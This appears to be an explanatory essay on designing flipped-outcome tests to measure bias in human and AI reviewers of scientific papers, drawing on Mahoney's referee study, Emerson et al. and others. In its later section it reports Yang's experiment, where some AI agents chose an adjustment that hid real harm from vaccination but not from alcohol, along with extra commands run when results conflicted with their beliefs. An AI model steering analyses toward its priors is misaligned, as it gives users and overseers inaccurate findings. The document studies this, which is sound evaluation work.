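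The neutral marker can be a clue if its length varies with the words it hides or if the surrounding grammar fits only one of the possible wordings. For example, "an" can precede "increase" but not "reduction". The writer can avoid this grammatical clue by hiding the whole phrase, including the article.

Since the check hides the numbers, it cannot find a wrong odds ratio or subgroup numbers that do not add up. It will also miss leftovers that don't indicate a direction, such as a reference to "both experiments" after the writer has cut one of them.

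## What leftovers do to a test of even-handedness

How much a missed leftover matters depends on what researchers want to conclude from the flipped-outcome test. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two versions differ only in their result.
2. Readers criticise the reversed version more, by a wider margin than chance would explain.
3. Therefore, the result caused the extra criticism.

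To call the readers biased, researchers need one more premise, which is that the result was not a good reason for the extra criticism.

A leftover makes the first premise false, because only one version then contradicts itself. Unequal writing, such as a new mechanism that is vaguer than the old one, also makes it false.

Unequal prior plausibility is a different problem from leftovers. Even when two versions of a paper differ only in their result, and that result causes the extra criticism, the reader may not be biased. A reader who had good reason to expect a benefit also has good reason to doubt a report of harm.

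*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises experiments of this type in political psychology. In these "outcome switching" experiments, people read about identical methods that lead to either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. The paper argues that switching the conclusion changes more than people's motives, and that the other changes can also affect their reasoning. A difference in ratings therefore does not prove that the motives were responsible.

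*VoirDire* (2026), which presents a method for combining the verdicts of AI judges, breaks down the effects of imperfect rewriting into separate terms. Adapted to reversed papers, the breakdown is:

difference in criticism = effect of the result + effect of accidental changes in quality + effect of other changes made in rewriting + noise.

A contradiction belongs in the second term and a change of spelling in the third. Running the test more often reduces only the noise. Adding more papers doesn't remove the effect of leftovers, because they are always in the reversed version and so don't cancel out. *VoirDire* requires checks to keep the effects of rewriting errors small compared with the intended change, but not to eliminate every error. Researchers who hope to detect a gap of 5 percentage points therefore need much cleaner papers than those who expect a gap of 40.

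### Mahoney's experiment on referees

Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) came close to satisfying the first premise. He chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which strongly supported behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for schoolwork. Other psychologists had recently argued that rewards undermine children's interest in an activity, so that they do less of it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied this.

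Mahoney invented an experiment on the question. Some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, some could use the puzzles without a reward, and some had no access to them. The important measurements came from a follow-up period after the rewards ended. In one version of the paper, the results supported the behaviourists. To make the unwelcome version, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of the rewarded children and those who had used the puzzles without a reward.

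The introduction, methods and bibliography were identical in both versions, and the bibliography was evenly divided between supporters and critics of behaviour modification. Referees who saw clear results received no discussion section. Mahoney told them that it was still in preparation and that the editor would evaluate it separately.

The paper therefore had no mechanism, conclusion or comparison with earlier studies where a leftover could remain. The experiment was also fictitious, so referees had no real result to remember.

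A third group of referees saw neither results nor discussion. The table gives each group's average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 and the share of referees who noticed an error in the paper.

| | Welcome results | No results | Unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | Not rated | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
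| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Noticed the error | 25% | 35.7% | 71.4% |

The methodology ratings are the most informative, because both versions described the methods in the same words. One referee of the welcome version found "little to criticize", while a referee of the unwelcome version complained of "so many problems with this paper".

However, the size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence intervals in Mahoney's paper are wrong because they are centred on the test statistics instead of the differences between the means. Recalculating from the means and standard deviations gives a difference of 1.8 points for methodology, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 3.5. Referees also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on methodology was 0.03, where 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.69.

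Referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as warmly as those who saw welcome ones. This suggests that unwelcome results lowered the recommendations, rather than welcome results raising them. The methodology ratings fit that explanation less well, since the average from referees who saw no results is roughly midway between the averages of the other two groups.

Two more groups received ambiguous results with a discussion section that interpreted them either for or against the behaviourists. Both groups tended to reject the paper, and the interpretation made no clear difference to their ratings.

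### An error in both versions

The error in the last row of the table was an accident. According to the methods section, the experimenters randomly divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The results table showed data for 12 children, the number Mahoney intended.

Three of the 12 referees who read welcome results mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome results. All 13 objections were correct, but the difference between the groups is still evidence of bias, because both groups read papers with the same error.

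If only the unwelcome version had contained the error, 10 of 14 referees might have mentioned it, compared with none in the other group. The difference would have been even larger, but it would have shown only that referees can spot an error. We can use a flaw to measure bias when it is in both versions. Leftovers are in only one, so they add criticism that has nothing to do with bias.

The difference is barely significant (p = 0.047), and it would not have been significant if one more referee of the welcome version had noticed the error. Referees who saw ambiguous results mentioned the error more often when the discussion was welcome (7 of 13) than when it was unwelcome (4 of 14). This second difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the explanation for the first.

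In an experiment published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues planted errors in a fictitious trial on preventing infections after orthopaedic surgery. They wrote two versions of it. All patients received antibiotics before the operation, and half received them for another 24 hours. In one version the longer treatment reduced infections, and in the other it made no difference. According to the team's abstract, on the Peer Review Congress page *Organizers and Advisory Board*, the trial had 3,308 patients, so that nobody could fairly call it too small.

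Science News' *Journal bias* reports that both versions of the test manuscript contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The team chose a question that doctors were still debating, so that either answer would matter to patients. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript within the year, but not which one it was.

Of the 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from an association of science editors, lists three signs of bias. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version (97.3% against 80.0%), scored its methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53) although the section was identical in both versions, and found fewer of its errors (0.41 against 0.85 on average). Even reviewers of the no-difference version missed, on average, more than four of the five errors.

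The preference varied between the two journals that took part. At one, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. A later experiment at a psychology conference also found a preference for significant results, though not a huge one, according to Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*

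Emerson and colleagues turned an effect into no effect, so their experiment measures whether reviewers prefer positive results, not whether they are harsher on an unwelcome effect than on a welcome one. But planted errors would work just as well in a paper whose effect had been reversed in direction.

### What contradictions do to the numbers

Suppose researchers reverse 100 papers and collect one review of each original and one of each reversed version. The figures in this example are invented. The reviewers allege a serious flaw in 30% of the originals and 50% of the reversed versions. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

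Someone then checks the allegations and finds that 14 of the 50 against the reversed versions rest on real contradictions, such as a caption that still describes a benefit. Without these, the rate of allegations is 36% for the reversed versions and 30% for the originals. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point gap runs from about −7 to 19, so there may be no bias. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points would require about 960 reviews of each version.

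Reporting 6 points as the corrected bias would be a mistake, because subtracting the justified objections assumes they had no effect on the rest of the review. Without the contradiction, some of the 14 reviewers might have alleged a different flaw, in which case 6 is too low.

On the other hand, a contradiction can make a reader distrust the whole paper and criticise parts that are fine, in which case 6 is too high. Mahoney found a correlation of 0.94 between referees' methodology ratings and their recommendations, and suggested that their general impression of the paper may have influenced how they rated its parts.

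Bias can also cause some of the justified objections. Like Mahoney's referees, a reviewer who dislikes a result may find a real contradiction only because they looked harder than usual. But the originals contain no matching contradictions, so we can't tell how many the same reviewer would have found in a paper whose result they liked.

Leftovers can also hide bias. Suppose an agent distrusts supplements and so dislikes the original papers, which report a benefit. Without leftovers, it would allege flaws in 44% of the originals and 30% of the reversed versions. If leftovers raise the rate for reversed versions by 14 points, the two rates are equal and the agent appears fair.

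### Is it rational to doubt a surprising result?

A reader can have good reason to trust one version less than the other, even if both are equally well written and free of leftovers. A reader of the invented trial might be 90% sure that the supplement prevents delirium and think there is a 10% chance that it causes delirium. Suppose this reader also believes that 90% of trials are reliable, a reliable trial always finds the right direction, and an unreliable one finds it half the time.

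The chance of a reliable trial that reports harm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of an unreliable trial that reports harm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After reading the reversed version, the reader should therefore think the trial is unreliable with probability

0.05 / (0.09 + 0.05) = 36%.

For the original version, which reports a benefit, the probability is

0.05 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05) = 6%.

The methods are identical, but a rational reader should think the reversed trial is six times as likely to be unreliable. This reader should still take the evidence into account, raising their belief that the supplement causes delirium from 10% to 68%.

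*Reasoning about climate change* makes the same argument without the numbers. When new evidence conflicts with much of what someone knows, they can rationally conclude that the source is unreliable. Researchers therefore have to account for prior beliefs before they blame political loyalty for someone's doubts. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* adds that when people don't change their minds after reading unwelcome evidence, this does not prove bias, since they may have given the evidence some credit and still found it insufficient.

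In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Koehler tested scientists with strong prior beliefs. A 2013 blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, describes the experiment. Koehler sent a questionnaire to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics. About 74 of the parapsychologists and 39 of the sceptics replied. Each respondent evaluated a made-up telepathy experiment of either high or low quality, with either positive or negative results. The quality depended on features such as the method of randomisation and whether the judges were blind.

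Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments that agreed with their beliefs. The tendency seemed stronger among the sceptics, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). A sceptic could defend this by pointing out that telepathy would overturn a lot of well-tested science, so an error in the experiment is more likely. The parapsychologists could give a similar defence based on the studies they trusted. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which group's prior beliefs are justified, or whether the respondents simply disliked the results.

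The respondents also wrote comments, most of them negative. The high-quality experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the low-quality one, so a flipped-outcome test that only counted written objections might miss differences that a rating scale would detect.

The calculation above justifies a lower overall estimate of the trial's reliability, but it doesn't identify what went wrong, so it isn't a reason to object to the sample size in only one version.

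Searching harder for errors in the trial with the unexpected result is more difficult to judge. A reviewer with limited time might sensibly spend it on the trial that is 36% likely to be unreliable instead of the one that is 6% likely. This could explain part of what Mahoney and Emerson and colleagues found. But if every reviewer did it, flawed studies with expected results would pass review more easily, and each one would make the expected result seem better supported. An AI agent has less of an excuse, since it can usually check both trials thoroughly.

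Researchers can partly separate these explanations by asking some readers to judge the methods before seeing the results. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* reports four experiments of this kind with 4,010 participants. Comparing people with similar political views showed that those who knew the results were influenced by their beliefs when they judged the methods, relative to those who judged them blind. They mostly marked down unwelcome evidence, as Mahoney's referees did in their recommendations.

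*Of preferences and priors*, which also reports on four studies with 4,010 participants, models what people wanted to be true separately from what they expected to be true. Each independently biased their evaluations, so expectation alone cannot explain the whole effect. How much of expectation's share was irrational is still debatable.

Researchers could also assign the prior beliefs at random. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, one group of people read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe strongly in the theory it had read about. Similarly, researchers could give half the agents encouraging background material about an imaginary supplement and the other half discouraging material, then show all of them the same trial. They wouldn't need to reverse a result, so there could be no leftovers. But an agent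 may treat a belief from its instructions differently from one it learned in training.

### Changing the subject instead of the result

Yang's August 2026 experiment also avoids reversed papers. Each comparison uses identical data and changes only what the data are said to describe. In the medical task, AI agents analysed 20,000 synthetic patient records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X".

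Yang measured the agents' beliefs in advance by asking them to choose the more likely of two claims, 162 times per subject area. All four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of the cancer and vaccination as the least likely. Similar tasks covered election fraud in the United States or Venezuela, and the chances of a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a Turkish attack on Cyprus. There were 1,800 runs in total.

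The medical data contained a real harmful effect, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, but the agents could choose between several analyses. Adjusting for follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure, made the harm appear smaller or disappear. Three of the four agents consistently concluded that alcohol was harmful but not that vaccination was, although the numbers were the same. GLM-5.2, for example, found harm in all of its alcohol runs but only 12% of its vaccination runs. The conclusions in the other two subject areas also tended to follow the agents' beliefs.

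This pattern could still be rational. An agent that expects vaccines to be safe should need stronger evidence of harm, and it might believe that vaccine studies require different adjustments. Yang therefore calls a conclusion that follows the agent's prior a "prior-aligned framing effect", and reserves "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the agent selects or evaluates evidence to favour that conclusion. Showing motivated reasoning requires evidence about how the agent did the analysis.

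That evidence came from a second medical dataset, in which the exposure had no real effect but the same wrong adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose the wrong adjustment for its final answer.

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccination | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
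| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 used this adjustment in 66% of runs when the adjustment hid the harm and never when it made harm appear. If the model had believed that vaccine studies need the adjustment, it should have used it in both datasets. GLM-5.2 did much the same. Some agents also ran more commands after finding the right analysis if its result conflicted with their beliefs. In the data with real harm, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 more commands for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly applied the same analysis whatever the subject, so the problem does not seem inevitable.

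The amount of freedom in the task also mattered. When the prompt specified which effect to estimate, the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 to 72 percentage points. When the prompt also stated that the two misleading variables came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54. A flipped-outcome test with a detailed checklist may likewise show less bias than one that uses an open-ended review.

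Changing the subject cannot fully replace reversing a paper's result. The agents analysed data themselves, so the experiment cannot show how they would judge someone else's explanation, hedges or citations. It also cannot show whether an agent is stricter about evidence that vaccines cause harm than about equally strong evidence that they protect, because the subject and the expected answer change together. The method also requires subjects similar enough for the same data to suit both.

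An editor could keep the invented trial's reversed numbers but replace the sleep supplement with a sedative that doctors already suspect of causing delirium, so that the harm would be expected instead of surprising. But in a full paper, the background, mechanism and earlier studies would have to change too, and some text about the supplement could easily be left behind.

### Ways to protect the test

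For researchers who still need reversed papers, there are several remedies, and each solves a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Write both versions from a neutral skeleton | Leftovers and unequal writing | The paper is less authentic, and one result may be more plausible |
| Rewrite the original too | Unequal writing | Leftovers |
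| Omit the discussion from both | Most leftovers | The test cannot cover explanations or citations |
| Plant the same flaw in both | The lack of a shared flaw to compare | Leftovers can still prompt a harder search |
| Score justified criticism separately | Objections to real contradictions | Their effects on the rest of the review |

A neutral skeleton is a paper with every part that depends on the result left blank. The writer fills the blanks once for a benefit and once for a harm, using sentences of the same form, as in the matched conclusions about reducing or increasing the risk of delirium. Neither version is a revision of the other, and the blanks show where the result belongs. A writer who drafts the skeleton with the real paper at hand can still copy an "although" or a limitation that suits only the original, so the masking check is still worthwhile. If the study is fictitious,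 as Mahoney's was, readers have no original to find.

Rewriting the original as well works only if the side effects are equal in both directions. Reber and colleagues also assume that the side effects add to the effect of the feature under study without interacting with it. This assumption may fail if a biased reader forgives a clumsy sentence in a welcome paper but holds it against an unwelcome one. The clumsiness would then exaggerate the difference even if both versions were equally clumsy.

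Researchers can also use the reworded copy from the blind-guess check to look for side effects, by comparing its reviews with those of the untouched original. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the agents' answers agreed 98% of the time when the data was changed but the evidence was left intact, the same rate as when the agents were simply run again. If rewording a paper also changes its reviews no more than a second run does, researchers can be more confident that style did not cause the gap. They would need many runs, because reviews vary more than short answers.

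Omitting the discussion is the easiest way to remove many leftovers, and Mahoney's results show that readers can judge papers unevenly even when there is no discussion. Some of his referees complained about judging an incomplete paper, and an AI agent might also criticise the missing section. Telling readers of both versions that the section was left out on purpose should prevent most of these complaints.

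A planted flaw has to be equally serious in both versions. An unblinded nurse, for example, would be a poor choice for the invented trial. A nurse who knew which patients had taken the supplement and hoped that it worked might overlook delirium in them, which would make a benefit less believable but a harm more so. It would be better to state that three hospitals contributed 130, 140 and 150 patients to a trial of 400, because those numbers add up to 420 whichever group had more delirium. The flaw also needs to be moderately hard to find, since one that everybody or nobody finds cannot reveal a difference.

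Leftovers can still affect the test when researchers plant a flaw. A reader who notices a contradiction in the reversed version may check everything more carefully and so find the wrong total. Researchers can look for this by comparing how often the planted flaw was found by readers who mentioned a leftover and by those who didn't. The comparison is imperfect because careful readers are likely to find both.

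To score justified criticism separately, a judge sorts the objections into those that apply to both versions, those that apply to only one, and those that are false. The researchers then compare how often readers raised the first and third kinds for each version. Objections that apply to only one version should be left out of the measure of bias, but they are useful for repairing the papers. The judge may also have opinions about the supplement, so it helps to hide the direction of the result in each objection from the judge.

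It also helps to choose papers so that the reversed result is unwelcome to the agent in only half of them. Researchers can measure the agent's expectations beforehand, as Yang did. When the reversed result is unwelcome, bias and leftovers both add criticism to the reversed version. In the other papers, leftovers still do, but bias adds criticism to the original.

Suppose the reversed versions receive 20 points more criticism than the originals in the first half of the set and 8 points more in the second half. These figures are invented too. If bias and leftovers have the same effect in both halves, then

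effect of bias = (20 − 8) / 2 = 6 points,

effect of leftovers and rewriting = (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 points.

Each half should include some originals that report harm and some that report a benefit, because readers may treat the two differently whatever they expected. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), models that audited code disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances that the code was safe. The calculation will also be wrong if the writer took more care with one half of the papers, or if the agent reacts more strongly to a contradiction when it already dislikes the result.
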